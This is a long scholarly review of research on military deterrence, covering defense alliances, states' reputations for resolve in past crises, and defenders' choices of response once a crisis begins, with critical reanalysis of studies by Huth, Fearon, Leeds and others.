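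How an alliance affects deterrence depends on what its members promise. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003, using data for 1816 to 1944, that a state with a defense pact was less likely to become the target of a militarized dispute. Disputes were more likely when the potential attacker had been promised offensive help or neutrality.

Leeds and Jesse Johnson later extended the work on defense pacts to the whole world from 1816 to 2001. According to the news release *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), they found that countries with defense pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second result is relevant to the common worry that a state with a protector will start fights because it expects someone else to share the burden.

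Johnson and Leeds counted a pact only where it could plausibly affect a particular challenger, using rules that Williams lists. They dropped secret pacts, which can't deter anyone who doesn't know about them, and pacts whose terms did not cover the challenger. Where only one member had promised to help, they counted the pact only for the member that could expect the help.

Williams tried a simpler measure, whether the potential target had any defense pact, on data for 1816 to 2014 and found no significant effect in either direction. Williams suspects that the measure was too blunt, but the chapter's code also wrongly records the target as having no outside allies whenever it is allied with the potential challenger. If Germany is the potential challenger and France is the target, for example, the code ignores France's other NATO allies. This counts well-protected states as unprotected, so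 the null result is weak evidence against Johnson and Leeds.

### Standing alliances and new ones

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) posed a more serious challenge in *Do Alliances Really Deter*. They tested deterrence against the "steps-to-war" argument, which holds that a new alliance makes rivals feel threatened and respond aggressively. For each ten-year period in their data, they recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year and how often it was in conflict before and after that year.

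Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* summarizes research finding that, before 1945, both militarized disputes and wars became more likely after a state formed an alliance. From 1945 to 2000, new alliances were associated with fewer disputes but not fewer wars.

| | Johnson and Leeds | Kenwick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Potential targets with a relevant defense pact, against those without one, year by year | Conflict before and after the fifth year of a ten-year period, with and without a new alliance |
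| Period | 1816–2001 | 1816–2000 |
| Result | Fewer attacks on members | More disputes and wars before 1945; fewer disputes but no fewer wars afterward |
| Main risk of error | Members may have been safer to begin with | States may form alliances because danger is rising |

The two designs give different weight to the same alliance. The yearly comparison counts NATO, which dates from 1949, in every year of its existence, while a ten-year period with 1949 as the fifth year includes only its first few years.

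Comparing disputes before and after an alliance can also make a useful alliance look harmful. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of a dispute each year. A neighbor then rearms, which would raise the chance to 30 percent, but the state signs a defense pact and the chance rises only to 20 percent. The chance has doubled since the state signed, although it is a third lower than it would have been without the pact. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this problem but, as Chicago Policy Review reports, acknowledged that they had not fully solved it and so could not say that alliances caused the conflicts.

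The yearly comparison can also overstate how much alliances deter attacks. Governments don't like to promise protection to a state that is likely to need it soon. If they mostly sign pacts with states that were already fairly safe, members will suffer fewer attacks than other states even if the pacts do nothing.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, reply that their finding holds under many of the changes their critics made to the research design. They accept that one change alters the result, but argue that this change suits a test of the steps-to-war argument, not a test of deterrence. They add that both arguments could be partly right.

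James Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* suggests how. Morrow uses a formal model to work out when an alliance should provoke and when it should deter, and concludes that both camps in the debate included cases that can't help decide the question. Morrow then reanalyzes both sets of data and finds suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they don't.

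One plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that a state that already has a hostile rival risks little by finding a protector, while a pact aimed at a state with no current quarrel may create one. On balance, the evidence suggests that established defense pacts reduce challenges, but it's much less clear that signing a new one does so quickly.

Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, connect this research to the puzzle in the crisis data. In their model, a challenger's doubts that an ally will help lead to more disputes, but they also lead the threatened state to make concessions instead of risking a war it might have to fight alone. Johnson and Wolford test this on disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances. They find that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but the disputes that do occur escalate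 less.

A reliable alliance should face few challenges, but those it does face should be more dangerous, as Fearon's argument predicts. A failed threat should be more likely to end in war when the alliance is firm, and in concessions when it is doubtful.

Allies can also influence the state they protect. Hwang (2025) found that a defense pact with a major power has an additional restraining effect during international crises. An ally that can restrain the state it protects may prevent a war that no threat to the challenger would have stopped.

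### How often allies keep their promises

In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that over two centuries, when a war triggered an alliance's obligations, the members honored the alliance about two thirds of the time and violated it about one third. The estimate depends partly on definitions and coding rules, so they calculate several versions, some for whole alliances and some for individual allies.

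A two-in-three chance of war may be enough to deter any challenger that would lose more in a war than it would gain from an unopposed conquest.

The historical rate probably understates how reliable alliances are, because it covers only alliances tested by war. If challengers avoid states whose allies look reliable, the most reliable alliances will rarely appear in the data. This bias would disappear only if challengers were bad at telling reliable alliances from unreliable ones.

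Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members. A few closely related cases account for the drop among these larger alliances, so the finding is weak evidence that modern allies are generally less trustworthy.

An average also can't show changes in a particular government's commitment. CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) argues that the credibility of American nuclear protection was fading because the Trump administration was openly reexamining its alliances. It adds that acquiring nuclear weapons had become a legitimate policy option in Japan, Korea and Ukraine. This is commentary rather than measurement, but a yes-or-no variable for alliances would miss the change it describes. The American treaties with Japan and South Korea were still in force, so a data set would have coded both countries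 as before.

### Promises, troops and nuclear weapons

A defender can support its promise in two ways. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, or it can sink costs by spending money or effort in advance on something like a base.

A pledge gives the defender a stronger reason to fight when the time comes because, in Fearon's model, it faces audience costs only if it retreats. The money for a base is spent whether or not the defender later fights, so the spending alone doesn't change its choice. The base is still evidence of commitment because an indifferent government would probably not have paid for it.

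*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares the two methods for nuclear guarantees, asking whether a nuclear state can deter attacks on its allies just by announcing that it will defend them, or whether it has to place nuclear weapons on their territory. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Fuhrmann (2014) concludes that commitments backed by nuclear weapons based elsewhere are just as effective, and that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe is particularly weak.

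The policy conclusion goes a little further than this comparison supports. If nuclear states place weapons abroad mainly where they see the greatest danger, the host countries would have suffered more attacks without them, so equal rates of attack could mean that the weapons helped. Even so, the finding is evidence against the belief that a promise of nuclear protection is worthless unless the weapons are on the ally's soil.

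Conventional forces may work differently. Gartzke and Kagotani study whether American deployments to allies prevent challenges from arising, using annual data since the Second World War. They argue that forces near an ally, but not on its territory, may increase instability because they leave doubt about American intentions.

Both findings can be right. A missile or a bomber can reach the battlefield from far away, so moving it closer adds little to what the defender can do. Ground troops have to be present to stop a quick seizure of territory, and once they are there, an attacker can hardly avoid fighting them. Analysts should therefore treat a nuclear weapon stored in an allied country and an army brigade stationed there as different kinds of signal.

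### Using an alliance in an estimate

Before a crisis, a defense pact is a reason to lower the estimated chance of a challenge. The analyst should first check that the treaty is public, that it obliges the defender to fight, and that it covers the likely challenger. An established pact against a historical rival justifies a larger reduction than a recent pact against a state with which the members have no quarrel. If members of the defender's government openly doubt the treaty, the reduction should be smaller.

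Once the challenger has made its threat, the pact is mainly evidence about what the defender will do. A reasonable starting estimate is a two-in-three chance that an ally will fight if attack comes, which the analyst can adjust for troops already in place and the current government's attitude. But like other visible signs of high stakes, the pact is no longer a reason to expect the challenger to retreat. If immediate deterrence fails, a firm alliance also makes war more likely than concessions.

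The estimated chance that the threat will work should be higher than the 58 crises suggest for allies in general if there is evidence, such as diplomatic reports or intercepted messages, that the challenger expected the defender to break its promise. Mobilization would then give the challenger new information. The same applies to a promise or deployment that the defender makes only after the crisis has begun.

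The negative coefficient does not justify a defender distancing itself from an ally during a crisis, because an attack would become more attractive if the challenger learned that the defender might stay out.

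## Reading the defender's record in past crises

Besides the promises in its treaties, a defender has a record of how it acted when challengers tested it in earlier crises. Governments worry about that record. President Harry Truman justified fighting in Korea partly by arguing that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. In 1975, Gerald Ford's administration reacted aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship, because it wanted to show that the United States was still resolute after the Vietnam War.

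A state's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its willingness to risk war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that this reputation is worth protecting because backing down in one place encourages challenges elsewhere. Later researchers have disputed whether these reputations form at all, and how far they extend beyond the original opponent and issue.

### Huth's three codes

Huth classified the defender's last crisis as one of three types. In a put-down, the defender bullied its opponent into backing down. In a stalemate, it bargained firmly but flexibly, and the two sides avoided a fight without settling their dispute. In a diplomatic defeat, it gave way on the critical issues to avoid a military confrontation.

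He coded each defender twice, once for its last crisis with any state and once for its last crisis with the current challenger. He expected the crisis with the current challenger to matter more, because leaders learn most from events they have lived through. He predicted that a put-down would make the defender's next threat less effective by leaving the challenger resentful and determined not to retreat again. He expected a diplomatic defeat to hurt too, by making the defender's threats less believable, as seemed to happen to Britain and France after Munich. He thought a stalemate would help.

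Two of these predictions seemed to hold. Huth found that threats failed more often when the defender had either backed down or refused to compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same challenger. Past stalemates did not make threats more likely to succeed, and the defender's past conduct toward other states made no measurable difference.

The result for bullying fits poorly with the usual argument about reputation, which implies that a state known for courting conflict should be more feared.

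### What Huth compared the codes with

Fearon noticed a problem with the comparison. Each of the three codes is a yes-or-no variable, and a pair of states that had never met in a crisis scores "no" on all of them. When all three are in the equation, each coefficient therefore compares one kind of earlier crisis with no earlier crisis.

Suppose the defender's conduct in past crises makes no difference, but threats succeed 90 percent of the time between states that have never met in a crisis and 50 percent of the time between states that have. Put-downs, stalemates and diplomatic defeats would then each seem to reduce the success rate by 40 points.

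Fearon's equation with all three codes shows this pattern. The last column below applies it to a crisis where the two sides have equal forces at the point of conflict and after mobilization, and the defender uses tit-for-tat without being firm-but-flexible.

| Last crisis with this challenger | Coefficient | Standard error | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | | 87% |
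| Stalemate | −1.21 | 1.09 | 66% |
| Put-down | −2.32 | 1.12 | 39% |
| Diplomatic defeat | −3.01 | 1.44 | 25% |

Testing whether conduct matters means comparing the three coefficients with each other. Fearon tested whether they could all be the same and found that differences this large would appear by chance about one time in three. The data therefore don't show that the defender's behavior last time matters, but they don't rule it out, since only 40 crises are divided among the three codes and a test on so few cases would miss all but very large differences.

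The result for bullying and backing down also depends on which variables are included. When Fearon added the defender's nuclear status to Huth's preferred equation, which leaves out the code for stalemates, the coefficients shrank to −1.31 for a put-down (standard error 0.88) and −2.12 for a diplomatic defeat (standard error 1.30). Neither is statistically significant at the usual level.

### Whether the two states had met before

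Fearon replaced the three codes with a single variable for whether the challenger and defender had faced each other in an earlier crisis. Its coefficient is −1.91, with a standard error of 0.97, which is just statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For two states of similar rank with equal local forces and a tit-for-tat defender, the equation gives a threat an 80 percent chance of success in their first crisis and 37 percent in a later one.

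Fearon's published raw counts contain an error. He reports that deterrence failed in 2 of the 18 first crises (11 percent) and in 18 of the 40 repeat crises (45 percent). These add up to 20 failures, but the data contain 24.

The most likely explanation is that 18 is the number of successes in the repeat crises, not the number of failures. Adding the 16 successes in first crises gives 34, the total Fearon reports in his later article. The failure rate in repeat crises would then be 22 of 40, or 55 percent, and the contrast would be stronger than he claimed.

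If the missing failures belonged to the first crises instead, the rates would be 33 percent and 45 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Such a small gap would be hard to reconcile with the size of the coefficient in Huth's regression. The correction still rests on arithmetic, but readers can check it by counting the cases in his replication data on Harvard Dataverse.

Fearon's selection argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern may have a simpler cause. Some states face each other in repeated crises because they have a serious quarrel, and serious quarrels are harder to settle by threats, whatever either side learned the last time. Under both explanations an earlier crisis is a bad sign for deterrence, so an analyst can use the finding without choosing between them. The pattern is only a tendency, though. Britain deterred Guatemala over Belize in 1975 and again in 1977,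 although Fearon thinks Guatemala may have expected resistance the second time.

The order of the three coefficients also fits Fearon's theory poorly. In Fearon's theory, a defender that gave way in the last crisis (a diplomatic defeat) should look less willing to fight than one that bullied its opponent (a put-down). It should therefore attract more opportunists, who are easier to deter once the defender responds, so threats should succeed more often after a diplomatic defeat than after a put-down. The estimates suggest they succeed less often, as Huth would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

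Signorino and Tarar tested the same codes in their model of both governments' decisions, along with codes for how the defender's last deterrence crisis with any state had ended. The final version kept only the code for stalemate with the challenger. A defender whose last crisis with the challenger ended in stalemate is more willing to fight (coefficient 8.43, standard error 4.24), but this doesn't make the challenger hold back in any of their three hypothetical crises. In the weakest one, where the defender would otherwise have given way, it raises the chance of war from 2 percent to 99 percent. Because they dropped the other two codes, the comparison group again mixes first meetings, put-downs and diplomatic defeats.

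Huth found no effect from the defender's conduct toward other states, which counts against the strong version of Schelling's argument. But Fearon points out that if conduct toward the same challenger has no clear effect in these data, we would hardly expect conduct toward other states to have one.

### What leaders say about their opponents' past

Several scholars have searched the records of what leaders said and wrote for evidence of reputations, and found little. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo summarize this work in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) before arguing against it.

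Ted Hopf studied how Soviet leaders interpreted American behavior in peripheral regions and reported that they drew no conclusions from it about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Daryl Press examined European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behavior from its record of backing down. He argued that they looked instead at its current power and interests.

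Jonathan Mercer argues from psychology that leaders attribute an adversary's unwelcome actions, such as standing firm, to its character. They attribute its backing down to circumstances, which may not recur, so it doesn't gain a reputation for weakness. Mercer therefore thinks a state can earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but can't really lose one.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make two objections. One is that interests and reputation aren't rival explanations, because governments learn about an opponent's interests partly from its past behavior. Leaders who conclude from a past episode that an opponent cares little about an issue may then cite its low interest without mentioning the episode. Press accepts that using an opponent's history to assess its interests would count as evidence for reputation, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think he paid little attention to this indirect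 effect of past behavior.

The other objection is that leaders have already taken the defender's record into account before a crisis begins, as in Fearon's selection argument, so their discussions during the crisis focus on new information such as mobilizations. Anyone who studies only the crisis will therefore miss most of the record's influence.

The Falklands War illustrates both objections. Before Argentina invaded in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had negotiated over colonial issues ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. He and others concluded that Britain would not use force over the islands. After the invasion, Argentine officials kept saying that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, but there is little sign that they discussed Britain's past conduct. A researcher who read only the post-invasion records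 would conclude that reputation played no part.

Huth and Russett's rules for selecting cases exclude this one. If a weak record matters because it tempts challengers to act before the defender has said anything, data sets of threats and counterthreats will tend to leave out the crises where it mattered most. Britain's record was not the only cause of this war, because the junta also had domestic reasons to want one. The record also misled the junta about whether Britain would fight, which it did.

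### Who gets challenged next

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore asked whether a state's past conduct predicts new challenges. To illustrate their argument, suppose outsiders know only that a certain state's losses in a war would be somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A challenger demands something worth 40 to the state, and the state gives way. Outsiders can infer that its losses in a war would exceed 40. Their estimate of the chance that it would surrender something worth 60 rises from 40 percent to 67 percent, and some states that would have left it alone will now find a challenge worthwhile.

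Outsiders can use a state's past retreat to predict what it will do in the next dispute only if fighting would be about as hard for it then. They learn much less if the state gave way because its army was busy elsewhere that year, which is the kind of explanation the leaders Mercer studied tended to assume.

Their data cover 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. For every pair of states in every year, they recorded whether one began a dispute with the other. A state acquired a bad record if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it fought and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes such as compromises and lost wars. Each record counts in full the following year, then loses a tenth of its original weight each year until it reaches zero.

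| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers other than the state it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |
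| Yielded over territory last year; chance of a new territorial challenge | More than 15 times as high |

These are relative figures, and the chance that one state challenges another in a given year is usually tiny. But a state has many potential challengers. If 20 of them each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting a dispute, the chance of at least one dispute that year is about 10 percent. If each state's chance rises by 60 percent, to 0.8 percent, the chance of at least one dispute rises to about 15 percent.

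The finding about yielding is fairly robust. It holds with a different data set on crises, and with a method that compares each pair of states only with itself at other times. That method removes lasting differences between pairs, but not temporary ones. For example, a government in temporary trouble may both give way and attract challengers, even if no one draws any lesson from its conduct. The evidence that victory helps is weaker, because the benefit appears only when the analysis controls for how many disputes the state had recently been in. There is a reasonable argument for that control, since active states both win more fights and face more challenges.

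Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also mention two earlier studies with less clear-cut results. Joseph Grieco found that states that had failed to use force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, but that states defeated in past crises faced fewer. Perhaps the winner already had what it wanted. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, a state that had backed down was more likely to start the next dispute itself. This is evidence that governments try to repair their reputations, not that others thought less of them for backing down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore count only the disputes that others began.

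### When a state expects to be tested again

If yielding invites new challenges, a government should be more reluctant to yield when it expects more of them. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Todd Sechser tested this on the outcomes of more than 200 coercive threats. States gave in more often when the state threatening them had limited ability to make further challenges. This suggests that targets consider the record they are creating, though the study doesn't test whether a threatener's own past conduct makes its threats work.

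Sechser's earlier article *Goliath's Curse* (2010) used the same idea to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. Giving in to a powerful state damages the target's reputation, so the powerful state ought to compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that military strength makes it harder for the threatener to judge how much compensation the target needs.

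This suggests another reason why Huth's bullying defenders did badly. A challenger that has already been forced to back down once may expect that doing so again would only bring further pressure. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 58 crises, but it would explain how a record of toughness could make a threat more believable but less effective.

| Research | What it measures | What it found |
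|---|---|---|
| Huth, as reanalyzed by Fearon | Success of threats within 58 crises | An earlier crisis lowers success; no reliable difference between kinds of conduct |
| Hopf, Press, Mercer | How leaders explained and predicted opponents' behavior | Little sign that backing down creates a reputation for weakness |
| Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo | New challenges | More after yielding, fewer after a victory |
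| Grieco | New challenges by the same opponent | More after not using force, fewer after a defeat |
| Clare and Danilovic | New challenges by the state that backed down | More after backing down |
| Sechser | Whether targets give in to threats | More often when they expect no further challenge |

Most of the conflict between these results disappears when new challenges are separated from outcomes within a crisis. The main remaining disagreement pits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo against the historians of decision-making. The statistical evidence is stronger on whether states behave as though the past matters, but it can't show what their leaders were thinking.

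Opinion has moved in the same direction. A 2021 review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, calls the books it covers an important step toward consensus that reputation matters, and focuses on when it does. Writing in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point to similar findings elsewhere, including evidence that governments are more likely to face further challenges if they make concessions to separatist rebels. A critic who replied to them there grants that America's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to be able to coerce another, which is consistent with the evidence.

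### When a record carries over

The American debate in 2013 over whether to punish Syria for using chemical weapons revived these questions. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton ask whether a reputation can transfer from one administration, opponent, period, issue, region or crisis to another. The evidence is stronger for some of these transfers than for others.

A defender's record in past crises is most informative to the opponent it faced in them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo estimate that backing down raises a state's risk of being challenged again by more than 100 percent, but by only about 60 percent when they exclude the state that won the concession. Bystanders therefore draw lessons too, but weaker ones. Huth's data also suggest that the opponent learns the most, since he found effects only for past crises with the current challenger.

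The issue in dispute matters at least as much. A state that has yielded over territory is far more likely to face another territorial challenge. Yielding over something else has a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect falls just short of statistical significance. Part of the fifteenfold difference probably reflects unsettled border disputes, which would have produced new challenges anyway. Disputes over another state's regime show a similar pattern, but disputes over its policies do not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that "policy" covers too many different things for one dispute to help much in predicting the next.

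Research on leaders is less consistent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no reliable difference between states still led by the person who had yielded and states that had since replaced that leader, so a new government probably inherits much of the old one's record. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders also acquire their own reputations, which their choices at home may shape as much as their foreign policy does. Soviet officials, for example, were reportedly impressed when Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers. Goldfien and colleagues report growing agreement that both states and leaders have reputations, citing Lupton (2020) and survey research by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018).

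Survey experiments are useful because they can change one fact about a leader's past and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with historical cases. But the respondents are judging an imaginary crisis and lose nothing if they are wrong. A sensible working rule is to give extra weight to a leader's own past conduct when there is any, and otherwise to rely on the state's record.

Age should count too, though the ten-year fade in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's measure is an assumption and not a finding.

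A defender's recent concession to the same opponent on a similar issue is a good reason to expect another challenge, but a much weaker reason to expect the defender's next threat to fail. In Chad in 1983, for example, France's earlier passivity had probably encouraged Libya's threat. But because France had been passive, Libya learned something new from its firm response, and held back.

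## Choosing a response once the crisis has begun

When Libya threatened Chad in 1983, France could not change its record, but it could choose how strongly to answer Libya's military preparations and how much to offer in negotiations. Huth measured both choices by defenders in the 58 crises and concluded that reciprocity in military and diplomatic behavior contributes strongly to successful deterrence.

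### Matching forces and leaving a way out

A defender follows a tit-for-tat policy if its military preparations are in proportion to the challenger's. If the challenger moves 20,000 troops to the border, a defender that sends about 20,000 is matching, one that sends 80,000 is overmatching, and one that sends 2,000 is undermatching. A firm-but-flexible defender refuses the main demand but offers to compromise, while a bullying defender offers nothing and a conciliatory one gives way. Huth coded each policy as a yes-or-no variable. In the typical crisis the defender matched the challenger's preparations but was not firm-but-flexible.

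These policies respond to two opposite worries about why crises escalate, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1976. In the deterrence model, a crisis escalates because the challenger doubts the defender's strength or will, so the defender should show both. In the spiral model, a crisis escalates because each side sees the other's preparations as a provocation and responds with its own, so the defender should show restraint. Sending troops to the border, which is the right move under the deterrence model, may therefore be a mistake under the spiral model.

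Huth's recommended policy is meant to fit both models. Matching the challenger's preparations shows that the defender is willing to fight, and not exceeding them avoids provocation. An offer of compromise gives the challenger's leaders a concession to show at home, so they can retreat without losing face.

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar dilemma in terms of threats and promises. A challenger considering retreat has to believe both that the defender will fight if attacked and that it won't exploit the retreat by making new demands. Restraint makes the promise more believable but can make the threat look weak. Violence does the reverse, and it can also make retreat more embarrassing for the challenger's leaders.

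### How well Huth's result holds up

The coefficients for both policies are positive in each of four equations that Fearon fitted to Huth's data. They are 1.8 to 2.2 times their standard errors, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both policies are *ex post* signals, which Fearon's theory and the classical one both predict will help, so the result can't show which theory is right.

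Signorino and Tarar also find that tit-for-tat and firm-but-flexible diplomacy both help, and that tit-for-tat helps more. They compare three hypothetical crises. When the defender's position is weakest, with the challenger having twice its forces, neither policy prevents an attack. In the middle case, only tit-for-tat deters the challenger. When the defender's position is strongest, either policy is enough.

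It is less clear which policy matters more. Among the 24 crises after the Second World War, Fearon finds almost no correlation between tit-for-tat and success (0.07), but a fairly strong one for firm-but-flexible diplomacy (0.44).

Signorino and Tarar's model also can't show that these policies work by saving face. Following Huth's argument, they allowed both policies to affect only how much the challenger values the existing situation. If matching actually works by convincing the challenger that the defender will fight, the effect would still appear in their model as a change in that value.

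Both reanalyses use Huth's coding, so they would repeat any mistakes in it. But Fearon cites a 1983 study by Zeev Maoz that reached similar results with different data.

### Problems with the coding

A defender can match the other side's forces only if it has enough troops available. Japan matched the Soviet force in 1937 but not in 1938, when it was also fighting in China. If the defenders that match tend to be strong or not fighting elsewhere, some of the success attributed to tit-for-tat may be due to those advantages. The equations control only crudely for the balance of forces, and the immediate balance already includes troops that the defender sent in response.

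It can also be hard to tell which act a defender is matching. Murauskaite (2024), in *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, notes that both sides in a crisis often see themselves as victims responding to an affront, but disagree about which event was the affront. Each may then think it is only matching the other's actions, while the other sees its response as a new escalation.

Hindsight can more easily bias a coder's judgment of whether diplomacy was flexible. Suppose a defender refuses to give up a province but offers talks about the border. A coder may call the offer a well-judged compromise if the challenger backs down, but a sign of weakness or an empty gesture if the challenger attacks. Huth and Russett made the same complaint about Lebow and Stein's judgments of intent. It would be safer to give coders only documents from before the challenger's decision and hide the outcome from them.

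Huth and Russett add to the problem by coding major concessions under threat as a failure. A defender that makes such concessions is also likely to be coded as conciliatory, so conciliation will correlate with failure partly by definition.

Even if every case were coded correctly, the challenger's aims could explain part of the result. A challenger that wants something limited is easier to compromise with and easier to deter.

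### Restraint and violence in 300 crises

Beardsley and colleagues studied all 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 in the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since 1918. The project defines a state as being in crisis when it sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond, and thinks military hostilities have become more likely.

The study divides the start of each crisis into three moves: the challenger's first act, the defender's response, and the challenger's reply. It codes each move as violent or non-violent, then tests which characteristics of the two states make a non-violent response or reply more likely. It estimates one equation for the defender's response and one for the challenger's reply, and does so jointly to allow for unmeasured influences on both.

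Actions are most informative when they are out of character, so an opponent is unlikely to mistake a powerful state's restraint for weakness. Restraint should also work better against a state whose public or allies dislike unnecessary violence.

| Prediction | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Defenders answer restraint with restraint when the challenger is strong or has much at stake | 2 of 4 (challenger's military spending; its number of alliances) |
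| Challengers answer restraint with restraint when the defender is strong or has much at stake | 0 of 4 |
| Defenders answer violence with restraint when the challenger is democratic or stable | 0 of 2 |
| Challengers answer violence with restraint when the defender is democratic or stable | 0 of 2 |
| Defenders answer restraint with restraint when their own public or allies favor it | 1 of 3 (an ally with many other alliances) |
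| Challengers answer restraint with restraint when their own public or allies favor it | 2 of 3 (a good human rights record; an ally with many other alliances) |

Five of the 18 predictions were confirmed, which is more than chance would explain, since at the usual threshold for significance chance alone should confirm about one at most. But none of the predictions in the second row, the closest to the question of immediate deterrence, were confirmed. The study did not confirm that the defender's military spending or alliances make challengers more likely to return its restraint. This is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because three moves with two options each produce eight possible sequences, and 300 crises are few to divide among them. Challengers were less likely to return a defender's restraint when the defender faced a grave threat, which is the opposite of what was predicted.

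The roles also differ from those in Huth's data. A "defender" here is any state that experiences a crisis, and its "challenger" is the state it feels threatened by, so one state can play both roles in the same confrontation. In October 2002 an American delegation accused North Korea of acquiring technology for nuclear weapons, which made the United States the challenger. North Korea's admission the next day triggered a crisis for the United States, making it a defender too. The United States was directly or indirectly the challenger in five of the six crises that Beardsley and colleagues list as examples of a strong challenger's restraint being met with restraint. The finding may therefore reflect American pressure on weaker states as much as strength in general.

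A crisis can end badly even when the response is non-violent. In September 2002 President George W. Bush set out conditions for Iraq to disarm, and Iraq responded by admitting inspectors. The study lists this as a case of restraint meeting restraint, but the United States invaded six months later.

The study doesn't directly test Huth's policies because it puts all non-violent responses in one category. It doesn't distinguish between a defender that mobilizes 20,000 troops, one that mobilizes 200,000 and one that only sends a protest.

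Another unexpected result, more relevant to overmatching, is that states were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, perhaps because neither side feared a major war. In 36 of the crises, the states saw no grave threat, yet all three moves were violent. Many of these were border clashes, such as the firing between India and Pakistan in 2014. Beardsley and colleagues conclude that using force to shock an opponent into backing down is unlikely to work when little is at stake. They present this as one of their three principles for policymakers, but they had predicted something different and found this explanation afterward, so it needs testing on other data.

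### The sequence of events in 475 crises

*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) used the same project's written accounts of 475 crises to follow events more closely. Trained experts and a large language model coded who did what to whom in each sentence. To reduce errors, the researchers kept only details reported by two experts, or by one expert and the model.

Each sentence that describes at least one event counts as a step, and the median crisis has 13 steps. A statistical model uses how recently each of 140 behaviors and details appeared to predict how many steps remain. The researchers tested the model on crises they had not used to fit it. A behavior counts as escalatory if it raises the predicted number of remaining steps, and as de-escalatory if it lowers that number.

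For the Cuban missile crisis, the model first predicts about ten more steps. The prediction falls after signs of withdrawal and mediation, then rises when an American U-2 spy plane is shot down.

The overall results fit neither of Jervis's models well. In the deterrence model, signs of resolve should help end a crisis, but mobilizations, weapons tests and ultimatums tend to come when much of the crisis is still ahead. In the spiral model, violence should lead to more violence, but battles, retreats and large territorial gains tend to come near the end. Mediation and unconditional offers also come late. Douglass and colleagues think the pattern fits bargaining theories of war better, because fighting shows both sides who would win if it continued.

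These results are less damaging to the deterrence model than they seem, because the outcome measured is how much of the story remains, not whether the threat worked. If an account describes an invasion crushing the protégé in a single sentence, little of the story remains and the invasion looks de-escalatory. Mobilization naturally comes before fighting, whether or not it provoked the fighting. Douglass and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations, and that mediation may look helpful partly because the accounts tend to describe it at the end.

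They also conclude that states usually mirror each other, escalating when the other side does. This is plausible, but their prediction model can't show it or test tit-for-tat, because it records when each behavior last occurred but not which side was responsible. It therefore doesn't distinguish a challenger's first mobilization from a defender's matching one.

Douglass and colleagues cite a forthcoming chapter by Beardsley's team in *A Century of International Crises* as further evidence against immediate deterrence. The two studies draw on many of the same crises, and Wilkenfeld helped build both data sets, so they are not independent.

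### What to advise a defender

The best-supported advice is still to match the challenger's preparations, refuse its main demand and offer it a way to retreat. Neither of the newer studies measures those policies, so they don't refute this advice. But the direct evidence comes mostly from one set of 58 crises, and it suggests the approach is unlikely to work for a defender with half the challenger's forces.

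The evidence against overmatching is weaker than Huth's result suggests. His variable compares matching with a mixture of overmatching and undermatching, so the whole effect could come from defenders that did too little. Advice against overmatching also conflicts with the finding that a better local balance of forces helps. In one of Fearon's equations, a defender that moves from parity to twice the challenger's local forces gains less from the better balance than it loses by abandoning tit-for-tat. The equation may exaggerate that loss if undermatching is the more serious mistake. A defender that needs extra troops to prevent a quick defeat should probably send them and explain their limited purpose.

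Bluffing is even harder to judge from these data. Analysts can see whether the defender fought in the 24 crises where deterrence failed. In the 34 successes, the challenger never tested the threat, so a successful bluff looks the same as a sincere threat. The case against bluffing therefore rests mainly on what the defender would lose if the challenger called the bluff, not on evidence that bluffs usually fail.

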